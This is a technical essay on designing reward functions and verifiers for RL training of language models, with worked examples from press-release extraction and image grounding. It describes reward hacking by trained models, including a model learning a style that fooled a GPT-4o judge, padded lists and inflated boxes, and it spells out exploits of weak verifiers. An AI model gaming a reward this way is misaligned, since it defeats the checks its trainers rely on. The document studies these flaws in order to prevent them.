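Numbers are usually matched within a tolerance $\tau$, which allows for rounding. An output $\hat x$ earns full reward if $|\hat x - x| \le \tau$, where $x$ is the gold value and $\tau$ is a fixed amount or a percentage of $x$. Twinkle's *OlympiadBench Reward*, a scoring function for mathematics and physics competition problems, also normalizes units and fractions before comparing numbers.

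A tolerance makes sense for a measurement, but not for the number of people detained. With a tolerance of 1, the answer "2" is marked correct whenever the true count is 1, 2 or 3. Suppose these counts occur in 30%, 25% and 20% of the releases. A model that always answers "2" then averages 0.75 without reading any of them, while the best constant answer under exact match averages 0.30.

A count given as a range, such as "2 to 4", causes a different problem. If the verifier accepts any range that includes the gold value, "0 to 1,000" will nearly always pass. If the verifier searches the field for the gold number, the model can list every number from 1 to 20. The numeric match in NVIDIA's toolkit takes the last number in the response, so it would read "2 to 4" as 4. That is harder to exploit, but it grades a range given in good faith only by its upper end.

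It is better to specify in the instructions that the count field takes one whole number, and which number to report when a release gives a range. The original press-release data has fields called "minkilled" and "mincaptured", which suggests reporting the lowest figure. If users need both ends of a range, the record can have separate minimum and maximum fields, each scored by exact match.

### Regions of an image

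Some models return a region instead of text, for example a box around the button that a user has asked to press. The standard score for a predicted region $P$ and a gold region $B$ is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}.$$

It still gives credit to a box that is a few pixels off. A simpler alternative, the hit reward, gives 1 if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the gold box and 0 otherwise.

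Wang and colleagues write in their survey of reward hacking that models inflate their hit rates with extreme boxes, either a single pixel or the entire image. They cite *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which reports less extreme results. Training on the hit reward made the boxes smaller than the gold boxes, and training on IoU made them significantly larger. *GUI-G1* doesn't report boxes covering the whole screen, and neither reward would favour them much. Such a box hits only buttons at the centre of the screen, and its IoU for a button that fills 1% of the screen is 0.01.

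The hit reward does not depend on box size, so a one-pixel box in the right place earns the full reward. Zhou and colleagues attribute the growth in box size under IoU to the way GRPO selects among boxes of different sizes. Geometry also favours larger boxes. If the button measures 100 by 20 pixels, a box 5 pixels too large on every side has an IoU of 0.61, while one 5 pixels too small on every side has an IoU of 0.45. A model that is uncertain about the edges therefore scores higher by erring towards a larger box.

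To fix this, Zhou and colleagues added a third reward for placing each edge of the box close to the corresponding gold edge. It improved both hits and IoU when combined with the other two rewards, but it failed when used alone, and the model stopped producing answers in the right format. They suspect this happened because even bad boxes earned credit. Under their formula, a box that is off by a tenth of the screen on every edge earns 0.9, even if it misses the button completely.

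A model can score well on rewards for covering the target by selecting a huge region. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) describes a reward that averages precision (the share of the model's region that lies on the target) and recall (the share of the target that the region covers). For a target that fills 1% of the image, selecting the whole image earns $(0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505$. A single pixel inside the target also earns about 0.5, because its precision is perfect. The harmonic mean, F1, would give both answers close to zero. The paper doesn't report that its model exploited this, and it used the reward only in a short final stage of training. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) acknowledges that a broad crop can earn its bonus for covering small targets, and uses a separate IoU reward to encourage tighter crops.

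The same problem arises with spans of time in a video. *VideoTemp-o3* (2026) warns that a model rewarded on IoU alone may pick arbitrary spans, since any overlap earns some reward. The paper therefore subtracts a penalty when the overlap falls below a threshold.

If the user only needs a place to click, the designer can ask for a point, which has no size to score. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), on a model that operates phone and computer interfaces, describes a reward that checks only whether the point falls inside the gold box. More finely graded rewards performed about the same.

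### A language model as judge

The most permissive verifier is another language model, which takes the question, the gold answer and the output, and labels the output correct or incorrect. It can accept any paraphrase, but nobody can list in advance which outputs it will accept, so the designer doesn't know the easiest exploit until one appears during training.

Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a case that came up by accident in 16 training runs, which combined four models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, the share of its answers that the judge accepted began climbing steeply, from about 30% to about 95%. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions the model never saw in training, the share rose from about 5% to about 95%. No other run behaved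 like this.

The sudden jump on unseen questions made the researchers suspicious, so they checked whether the model's answers contained the gold answer or its main words. On a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the answers, but 6.7% passed this check. For the untrained model, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak on the training curve, but both are far above 6.7%.

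The model had learned a style that made its answers look careful and well organized. Grading the same answers five times gave nearly the same results, so the judge wasn't just inconsistent. The researchers then had a language model restyle the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and the judge's acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The judge had this bias before training, and the model learned to exploit it in one of 16 runs.

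They replaced the judge's long instructions with a short prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and haven't seen the problem since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since 15 of the first 16 runs showed no problem either. When the output is a record, the verifier can also limit the model's influence by showing the judge only the field's value, cut to a maximum length.

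### Why a fixed list is safer

The comparison of text rules suggests that, for any single value, leniency should come from a list of equivalent forms chosen before training, with no credit for anything else. If no string appears on the lists of two different values, whatever the model writes can be right for at most one value, and its average reward is the probability of that value. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by writing the most likely value.

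A similarity score $s$ gives no such guarantee. If the model assigns probability $p_g$ to each possible gold value $g$, an output $\hat y$ earns on average

$$\sum_g p_g\, s(\hat y, g),$$

and one string can collect credit from several values at once. This is how two provinces in one field earn 0.67 under token F1 when a guess earns 0.5.

The guarantee removes any gain from writing something other than a single best answer. However, it assumes that the gold answers are correct, and it doesn't prevent a model from giving the most common value every time. A wrong guess and a blank also receive the same reward, which is a problem for the design of penalties.

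A language model can help draw up the list of spellings. A person can review a few hundred proposed spellings before training, but can't review every output that a judge accepts during training.

### Misspelled gold answers

The press-release data is a good test because its gold answers are messy. In *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task*, the verifier converts both the output and the gold value to a standard spelling before comparing them. A table of aliases maps, for example, "paktya" to "paktia" and "nimroz" to "nimruz". The verifier then rewards either spelling on the 197 records with the odd one, about 4% of the 4,822, while "Paktika", a different province, still earns nothing when the gold value is "Paktia".

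The list of 34 provinces comes from an outside reference, because a list compiled from the gold answers would include their mistakes, such as regions like "southern Afghanistan" and cells that name several provinces. Before training, the designer can print every gold value that matches none of the 34 after normalization and decide each case by hand. A variant spelling becomes an alias. A region or a cell with several provinces has no single right answer, so it needs a different field or has to be removed from the training set.

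The post also includes a check that gives credit for naming any real province. If the designer added this credit to the match reward, the model could earn it by writing "Kabul" every time. The check is safe as a gate but redundant here, since any answer that matches a real province already passes it.

No list can catch a gold answer that is spelled correctly but names the wrong province. Such errors may do little damage if they follow no pattern. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compares two rewards for models that click on screenshots. One checks whether the click falls inside the gold box, and the other checks what the click does. The first sometimes rejects clicks that work. Over three training runs with each reward, average accuracy differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point on each of four test sets, and the paper concludes that the box's errors act as noise that averages out.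 Predictable errors, like the press office's odd spelling in the earlier example, deserve the designer's time first.

### Free text

The policy is hardest to apply to a field such as a one-sentence summary, where nobody can list every acceptable answer. The designer can sometimes replace the field with a choice from fixed categories. If that would lose what the user needs, the list can hold required elements instead of whole answers.

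Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tested a version of this on open-ended instructions. Before training, a language model picked out the key points of a reference answer and a few keywords for each. During training, the verifier finds those keywords in the output and compares their order with the reference. For each key point, the score is

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest sequence of keywords common to both, in order}}{\text{number of keywords found in the longer of the two sequences}},$$

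and the content reward is the average over key points. With three references, the verifier takes the best score for each point. The researchers also ran the checks on the reference answers themselves and discarded examples where even the reference scored badly.

Combined with simple checks of style and length, this reward beat BLEU, an older measure of overlapping word sequences. Averaged over five benchmarks, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 31.1 with this reward and 23.8 with BLEU, while a model with 7 billion scored 39.8 with this reward and 31.6 with BLEU. These benchmarks measure general quality, not whether each statement is true.

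Suppose the keywords for an incident summary are, in order, "detained", "three insurgents" and "Kandahar". The summary "Three insurgents detained in Kandahar" scores only 0.67, because two keywords have changed places. "Reports that troops detained three insurgents in Kandahar were false" scores 1, even though it denies that the event happened. Extra text doesn't lower the score unless it repeats a keyword, so the model can also pad the field until the style checks stop it.

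For free text, fixing the list in advance narrows what the model can exploit but doesn't remove the incentive to write something other than the best answer. A judge can catch the false summary, but it brings the biases that Su found. If the designer uses a judge, a keyword check kept out of the reward can serve as the second measurement, as the reference check did in the HotpotQA run. When the facts in the summary already appear in other fields, the safest choice is to reward those fields and give the summary no credit of its own.

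## Scoring a list of items

Some fields hold several values, such as the armed groups that a press release names. Even if the verifier matches each value correctly, the designer has to decide how much reward to give a list that omits a correct item or includes a wrong one. That decision affects how many items the model learns to list.

### Pairing given items with gold items

Suppose the gold list is "Taliban, Haqqani network" and the model writes "Taliban, Taliban". Code that checks whether each output item is in the gold list counts two matches. The gold list has two items, so the output gets full marks without mentioning the Haqqani network.

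One-to-one matching prevents a model from earning extra credit by repeating a correct item. Each answer item can match at most one gold item, and each gold item at most one answer item. If the model answers "Taliban, Taliban" and the gold list contains "Taliban" once, the second "Taliban" has no match and counts as an extra, like any wrong item. Some verifiers instead delete duplicates before scoring, so "Taliban, Taliban" scores the same as "Taliban" and the repetition is not penalized.

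Pairing is simple if each name has a fixed list of accepted spellings, because the verifier only pairs identical names after normalization. Boxes in an image are harder to pair because one box may overlap several gold boxes. Suppose two given boxes overlap two gold boxes as follows, measured by intersection over union (IoU).

| | Gold box X | Gold box Y |
|---|---|---|
| Given box 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
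| Given box 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Pairing the closest boxes first matches box 1 with X and leaves box 2 with Y, a pair whose overlap is 0.2. Matching box 1 with Y and box 2 with X gives both pairs an overlap of 0.6. If a match requires an overlap of at least 0.5, the first pairing has one correct box and the second has two. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity without trying every combination.

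The algorithm pairs as many items as it can, however poor the match, so most designers add a threshold. *VideoSeg-R1* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding objects in videos, counts a pair of boxes as overlapping only if their IoU is above 0.5. *MedMO* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for medical images using a reward without a threshold. The reward gives each pair credit according to how close the boxes are, even if they don't overlap.

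### What each measure pays for

Let $h$ be the number of matched pairs, $n$ the number of items the model gives and $m$ the number of gold items. The usual measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{h}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2h}{n+m}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{h}{n+m-h}.$$

Jaccard overlap applies IoU to lists by dividing the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. The measures give these scores for the gold list "Taliban, Haqqani network":

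| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban, Haqqani network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Taliban | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Taliban, Taliban | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Both groups and 20 wrong ones | 0.09 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Scoring a list on precision alone rewards the model for including only the item it is most confident in, and scoring it on recall alone rewards the model for listing everything. In an experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, a model trained with a recall-only verifier learned to pad its explanations.

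A reward can also measure recall without using the term. *Artemis* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a model to list the relevant objects in an image before answering a question about it. Matching the object in question earns 0.8, the other annotated objects share the remaining 0.2, and extra boxes carry no penalty. During training, the model tended to list many candidates, so the researchers set strict matching thresholds of 0.8 IoU for boxes and 0.9 text similarity for labels. These thresholds prevent near misses from earning reward but don't penalize longer lists.

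Deria and colleagues' reward for boxes has the same weakness. It divides the total score of the matched pairs by the number of gold boxes, and its optional deductions for extra and missed boxes default to zero. Another part of their reward discourages overlong outputs, which may reduce the problem.

F1 and Jaccard both penalize extra items. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, note that Jaccard rises whenever F1 does, so the two metrics rank outputs in the same order when the gold list is known. When the model is unsure what the gold list contains, the list with the highest expected F1 can differ from the one with the highest expected Jaccard.

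### Why an unsure model writes a longer list

Suppose the gold list has one item, and the model gives candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the average reward for listing one, two or all three. The any-match reward is 1 if the gold item is anywhere on the list, which is the same as recall with one gold item.

| List | Chance of containing the gold item | Any-match | F1 | Jaccard |
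|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.400 |
| A, B, C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

Under the any-match reward, listing everything always gets the highest score. Under F1, the best list is A and B. It contains the gold item 80% of the time and scores 2/3 when it does, for an average of 0.533. A model that writes only its single best answer scores lower on average, even if that is what the user asked for.

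Jaccard similarity discourages hedging when there is only one correct item. A list of two that includes the correct item scores 1/2, compared with 2/3 under F1. More generally, a list's expected Jaccard score is the average of its candidates' probabilities of being correct, so adding other candidates to the most likely one never raises it. The same is true when credit is scaled by list length.

F1 rewards hedging most when the model has no information about which candidate is correct. With $k$ equally likely candidates, one guess scores $1/k$ on average, while listing all of them always scores $2/(k+1)$. The full list's advantage approaches a factor of two as $k$ grows, which is why listing all 34 provinces scored nearly twice as much as a single guess.

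### When an item is worth adding under F1

The example follows from a general rule. Suppose the number of gold items $m$ is fixed, and the current list has $n$ items of which $H$ are right on average. Its expected F1 is $F = 2H/(n+m)$. Adding an item that is right with probability $p$ changes this to

$$\frac{2H + 2p}{n + m + 1},$$

which is higher than $F$ exactly when $p > F/2$. The model should therefore keep adding items, likeliest first, as long as each one's probability is above half the score of the list so far. When it stops, that score is the best achievable F1.

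Lipton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a classifier that labels a large set of examples. The best policy is to accept a label if its probability is at least half the best achievable F1. In the example with A, B and C, the best F1 is 0.533, so the threshold is 0.267. B's probability is above the threshold and C's is below it.

The threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach, so it is at most 0.5. A model that can reach an F1 of 0.9 gains by listing any item with a probability above 0.45, while a model that can only reach 0.2 gains by listing anything above 0.10. F1 therefore encourages longer lists from less accurate models, and a model is usually least accurate at the start of training.

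The threshold also depends on the other candidates. In an example by Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 is worth listing if it is the most likely one available. If there are many other items with probabilities of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the same item is not worth listing.

In the extreme case, a model gives every item the same probability $b$. A list of $n$ items then has an expected F1 of $2nb/(n+m)$, which rises with every item added. Lipton and colleagues conclude that such a model maximizes F1 by accepting everything, however rare the right items are. They illustrate the problem with medical articles, which can carry any of 26,853 subject labels. A classifier that loses the information it needs to recognize rare labels maximizes F1 averaged over labels by assigning those labels frequently.

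These results assume that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that items given a probability of 30% are right 30% of the time. They describe the list with the highest expected reward, which training may not find. The threshold is exact for a single list only if the number of gold items is fixed, and it can fail when the items depend on each other. Suppose the gold list is A alone with probability 0.3, and B and C together with probability 0.7. Listing B and C earns an average of 0.70, and adding A raises this to 0.71. But the rule would leave A out, because A's probability of 0.3 is below 0.355, which is half of 0.71.

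The loss in this example is tiny, but it can be much larger. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) shows that methods that use only each item's own probability, or that assume items are independent, can fall far short of the best expected F1. Including only items that are more likely right than wrong, a natural rule for an honest list, can also fall far short. If exactly one item is right, and A and B each have a 0.49 probability of being that item, the rule produces an empty list and an F1 of zero, while listing both gives an expected F1 of 0.65.

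### Limiting the gain from padding

A designer can keep the F1 formula but give precision more weight. The weighted version is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,h}{n + \beta^2 m},$$

and the argument above gives a threshold of $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, an item must have a probability above four fifths of the best score instead of half. In the example with A, B and C, the three lists now earn 0.500, 0.444 and 0.385, so the single answer wins. A model that knows nothing still does best by listing everything, but its gain over a single guess is at most 25%.

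Jaccard completely removes the gain from listing extra guesses when there is one gold item, but not when there are more. Suppose two of 40 possible groups are on the gold list and the model can't pick them out better than chance. Under Jaccard, one guess earns 0.025 on average and listing all 40 groups earns 0.050.

The rule in *VideoSeg-R1* does better on this test. Each good match adds $1/\max(n,m)$ to the reward, so the total is

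$$\frac{h}{\max(n,m)} = \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall}).$$

If the number of gold items, $m$, is known when the model answers, the best policy is to list the $m$ items most likely to be correct. Until the list reaches $m$ items, the denominator stays at $m$, so adding an item can't lower the expected reward. Beyond that, the expected reward is the average probability that a listed item is correct, and adding less likely items can't raise it.

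| List, with no knowledge of the two gold groups | F1 | Jaccard | Smaller of precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Two guesses | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| All 40 groups | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The disadvantage is that wrong items carry no penalty until the list reaches the gold length. If a release names three groups and the model can identify only one with high confidence, it can add two guesses without lowering its score. Under F1, the score would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 if both guesses were wrong. A designer who wants the model to leave out doubtful items needs to deduct points for each wrong item.

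These comparisons use average rewards, but GRPO doesn't exactly maximize the average because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of being the right answer, the reward is Jaccard, and a group has three outputs that name A and one that lists all three. If A is right, the full list earns 0.33 while the others earn 1, so its advantage is −1.73. If A is wrong, the full list still earns 0.33 but the others earn 0, so its advantage is +1.73. A is wrong 60% of the time, so training tends to reinforce the full list even though naming A has the higher average reward. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would favour A.

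### Object detection without a charge for absent objects

*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of list padding in a real training run. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, to find objects from descriptions. The prompt lists the objects to look for, and the model returns a list of labeled boxes. They added one to three descriptions from other examples to each training prompt so the model would learn not to report objects that aren't there.

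The first rewards were standard detection metrics. Average precision ranks the boxes for one category by confidence and summarizes precision as recall rises. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over categories and several overlap thresholds, while AP50 uses a single threshold, an IoU of 0.5.

Shen and colleagues calculated these measures with the official code for COCO, a widely used collection of labelled images. For each image, the code leaves out any category that has no gold box, so predicting a box for an absent dog doesn't lower the score. The model could therefore report every object in the prompt without penalty and avoid the risk of missing one.

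The model's outputs grew much longer, especially without the KL penalty, a term that keeps the trained model close to the original. The model also repeated boxes with identical coordinates and still earned a fairly high reward. These repeats can go unpenalized because wrong boxes that come after the last correct one don't lower average precision.

The COCO code causes less trouble in its usual role of scoring a whole dataset at once. Nearly every category then has a gold box in some image, so false reports count against the model. The flaw appeared when the researchers used the same code to score one image at a time, as a reward function must.

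To fix this, they multiplied the reward by a penalty based on the length of the list. With $m$ gold boxes and $n$ given boxes, the new reward, which they call odLength, is

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{m}{n}\right) \times \text{mAP}.$$

A list twice as long as the gold list can earn at most half the full reward. The table compares the resulting models on a subset of COCO, with all 80 categories in the prompt, and on OVDEval, a harder test that includes misleading descriptions.

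| Training reward | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| AP50 | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| mAP with length penalty | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

Training on plain mAP made the model worse, even when it was tested on mAP itself. The model trained with the penalty also beat the COCO mAP of 18.5 reached by ordinary fine-tuning on the gold answers. Its recall rose along with its precision, so its shorter lists contained more of the right boxes.

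The penalty may make larger models predict too few boxes. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with odLength raised its precision from 57.26 to 74.04 but its recall only from 47.58 to 48.67. Shen and colleagues note that discouraging extra boxes can slightly reduce recall.

The penalty also leaves part of the gap open, because it depends only on the number of boxes. If the model misses two objects in the image, it can report two absent ones without exceeding the gold length. Penalizing boxes in absent categories directly would close this gap.

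### Emotion words and three length penalties

*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that watches a video clip and lists the emotions a person shows, without a fixed vocabulary. The verifier has to accept different words for the same emotion, so it groups them before scoring. It reduces "happier" and "happiness" to "happy", replaces synonyms such as "joyful" with a common word, and then groups the words using five emotion wheels, diagrams that sort emotions into families. It drops duplicates and averages F1 over the five wheels.

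During reinforcement learning, the model began to write long lists of emotion words. The researchers explain that synonyms don't change the score, while more words give more chances to match the gold list. A new word lowers precision only if it falls into a wrong family that isn't already on the list. If its family is already on the list, the verifier deletes the word as a duplicate, so adding near-synonyms carries little risk.

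Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the score by one of three penalties. Each is 1 if the model gives no more words than the gold list has, and otherwise

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}.$$

The counts include synonyms, so repetition now lowers the reward. $P_2$ is the same formula as the penalty in *VLM-R1*. The researchers describe $P_1$ as the strictest and $P_3$ as the loosest. This is true of longer gold lists: if the model gives six words for a gold list of three, the penalties are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. With a single gold word, $P_3$ is the strictest. It is zero for any longer list because the logarithm of 1 is zero, while $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both $1/n$. The penalties give these average rewards when applied to F1 in the example with A, B and C.

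| List | F1 alone | With $P_1$ or $P_2$ | With $P_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A, B | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0 |

All three penalties make the single answer the best choice, but $P_3$ gives a list with the right word and one extra word the same reward as gibberish. Adding 1 to both counts inside the logarithms would avoid this, because $P_3$ for two words would then be 0.63 instead of zero.

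In the experiments, all three penalties stopped the overlong lists. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same team, reports that the model scored 62.52 on a test set of 532 clips before reinforcement learning.

| Penalty | One run | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | not reported |
| $P_1$ | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| $P_2$ | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| $P_3$ | 68.05 | 68.00 |

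The researchers prefer $P_2$ and $P_3$, because $P_1$ also reduced the reward during training. $P_2$ and $P_3$ have nearly the same score. The model trained without a penalty scored slightly higher, but it wasn't necessarily better, since the test groups synonyms the same way the reward does and can't fully penalize padding. The comparison mainly shows that shorter lists lowered the score by less than a point on a measure that favours longer ones.

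A length penalty trains the model to match the length of the gold lists in its training data, and that length may not suit another task. Lian and colleagues' trained model scored up to 1.9 points lower than their earlier model on tests where the only task is to classify a speaker's feelings as positive or negative. They attribute this partly to the model's tendency to give several detailed emotion words when one plain label would be enough.

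### Empty gold lists

Many press releases name no armed group, so the correct list is empty. Recall then requires dividing by zero, whatever the model writes. F1 and Jaccard do too if the model's list is also empty. The code needs a default value for these cases, and the choice affects whether the model learns to leave a list empty.

Waegeman and colleagues define 0/0 as 1 for F1, so when the gold list is empty, an empty list earns 1 and a list with even one item earns 0. Deria and colleagues work with medical images, where an empty gold list means there is nothing to mark, and they set the reward for boxes to 0.5 whatever the model outputs.

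| Default for an empty gold list | Model lists nothing | Model invents one item |
|---|---|---|
| 0/0 counts as 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every output gets the same default score when the correct list is empty, the model isn't penalized for inventing items. Under GRPO, the size of the default doesn't matter, because a constant shared by every output in a group cancels out. The model then learns about list length only from prompts where there is something to find. An empty list always scores zero on those prompts, so training encourages the model to list something every time.

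The trouble in *VLM-R1* was of this kind, since a category with no gold box in the image is an empty gold list.

Counting 0/0 as 1 teaches the model to leave lists empty, but the model can learn to do this too often. If 70% of releases name no group, a model that never fills in the field scores 0.7 on average. The penalty for a wrong item also varies. One invented group lowers the score from 1 to 0 when the gold list is empty, but only from 1 to 0.95 when it is added to a perfect list of ten. The model may therefore learn to leave the field empty in uncertain cases. The designer can reduce the share of releases without groups in the training data, and should track the score separately for releases that name groups.

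The default should apply only when the gold list is empty. Some code also sets precision to 1 when the model gives no items, since none of them is wrong. If the reward is the average of precision and recall, an empty list then earns 0.5 on every prompt. An empty answer similarly earned a quarter of the score in the *OCRia-1* tests.

Asking the model to write "none" avoids the division by zero but creates a new way to hedge. If the gold list is equally likely to be "none" or "Taliban", writing both has a higher expected F1 than writing either alone, as with two equally likely provinces. The verifier should give no credit to a list that contains "none" along with anything else.

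### Scoring the list of groups

For the incident records, the designer can convert each group name to its standard form, match the output names one to one with the gold names, and use the smaller of precision and recall as the score. If the gold list is empty, an empty output should score 1 and any other output should score 0. For the gold list "Taliban, Haqqani network", naming only the Taliban scores 0.5, and so does writing "Taliban" twice. Naming both groups and 20 others scores 0.09.

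If most releases name exactly one group, Jaccard gives nearly the same rewards. F1 is a better choice when omitting a group is a serious error and a person will check the list, because the user may want the extra candidates that F1 encourages. With any of these rules, the designer should compare the average length of the model's lists with that of the gold lists during training. In both *VLM-R1* and *AffectGPT-R1*, growing lists were the sign that the model was exploiting a flaw in the reward.

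## Setting penalties so that honest answers score best

A designer can discourage guessing by deducting points for each wrong item. The size of the deduction determines how likely an item must be to be correct before it is worth listing. Statisticians have worked since 1950 on the closely related problem of scoring a forecaster so that the honest forecast gets the best score.

### Proper scoring rules

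Suppose the model fills in the province as "Kandahar" and adds a number $q$, its stated probability that this is right. Let $y$ be 1 if the value is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule $S(q,y)$ is proper if a model whose true belief is $p$ gets the highest expected score,

$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0),$$

by reporting $q = p$. It is strictly proper if every other report scores lower. Chen and Yu (2021) define the term this way in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat the score as a penalty to be minimized, which comes to the same thing.

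They credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt to design a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. Written as a reward, the Brier score is $-(q-y)^2$, and its expected value is

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is $q = p$. The table compares the Brier score with a rule that gives a score of 1 minus the absolute error, for a model whose confidence in Kandahar is 70%.

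| Stated probability | Brier score | 1 minus the absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

The second rule looks just as reasonable, but it pays most for a false claim of certainty.

Brier's rule is one of many proper rules. Let $H(p)$ be the expected score of a model that believes $p$ and reports it honestly. For any proper rule, $H$ is convex. If the model believes $p$ but reports $q$, its expected score is the height at $p$ of the line tangent to $H$ at $q$. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the false report can't do better than the honest one. A designer can also start from any convex curve and use its tangents to define a proper rule.

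### A fixed penalty for each wrong item

Most structured outputs have no place for a probability, so the model has to commit to one date or one list even if it is unsure. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) uses a wider definition of properness that covers this case. A rule is proper for some feature of a belief, such as its average, if reporting that feature truthfully gives the highest expected score. The designer then has to work out which answer a rule makes optimal and whether the user wants that answer.

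For lists, the simplest rule pays +1 for each right item and −λ for each wrong one, and nothing for items left out. If an item has probability $p$ of being on the gold list, adding it changes the expected reward by

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda.$$

This is positive exactly when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

To make the model list only items above a chosen probability $t$, the designer sets $\lambda = t/(1-t)$.

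| Penalty λ | Lowest probability worth listing |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

The test applies to each item separately even when the items are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. If the Haqqani network only appears alongside the Taliban, each name still has its own probability and passes or fails on its own. Under F1, by contrast, the threshold depends on the score the model can reach.

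The rule also handles two awkward cases from list scoring. With one-to-one matching, a repeated name lowers the score by λ. An empty gold list needs no default value, because an empty output earns 0 and each invented group lowers the score by λ.

If missing a group is a serious error, the designer can deduct a further $\mu$ for each gold item the model leaves out. Listing a correct item then avoids that deduction, so the threshold for listing falls to $\lambda/(1+\lambda+\mu)$. With both penalties at 1, an item is worth listing when the probability that it is right exceeds one third.

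Designers often divide a list's score by the number of gold items to keep long lists from dominating training, but this can change which items are worth listing. Suppose the gold list is {A} with probability 0.4 and {B, C, D} with probability 0.6, and λ is 1. Without the division, answering {B, C, D} scores 0.6 on average and answering {A} scores −0.2. With the division, {B, C, D} scores −0.6 and {A} scores 0.2, because each item in {B, C, D} loses a full point when the gold list is {A} but gains only a third of a point when the gold list is {B, C, D}. Dividing by a constant, such as the average length of all the gold lists, avoids this.

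In standard GRPO, the division makes no difference because every output in a group has the same gold list, so the common factor cancels. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can move the threshold too.

### The most probable list or the most probable items

Exact match gives the highest expected reward to the most probable whole answer, which can differ from the list of the most probable items. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to {A}, 0.35 to {B, C} and 0.25 to {B}. Exact match then favors {A}, even though B has a 60% chance of being on the gold list, compared with 40% for A and 35% for C.

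| Output | Expected reward, exact match | Expected reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| {B, C} | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| {B} | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Empty list | 0 | 0 |

Exact match favours {A}. The additive rule favours {B}, which is the least likely of the three to be entirely right.

The better answer depends on how people will use the list. A historian who counts the incidents involving each armed group uses every name separately. B is the only name that is more likely right than wrong, so {B} is best for the historian. If a program acts on the list as a whole and fails when any part is wrong, {A} is better, since it is completely correct 40% of the time and {B} only 25%.

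The additive rule can favour a list that is certain to be wrong as a whole. If {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} are equally likely, each item has a probability of two thirds, and with λ = 1 the output with the highest expected score is {A, B, C}. This would be harmless in the historian's index, but it would break a tool call whose arguments have to agree with each other. There the designer should use exact match, at least for the parts that depend on one another.

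When the items have separate uses, the designer can set λ to the number of right items it would take to make up for one wrong one. If a false entry does the historian as much harm as three true ones do good, λ should be 3.

### Credit for leaving a field blank

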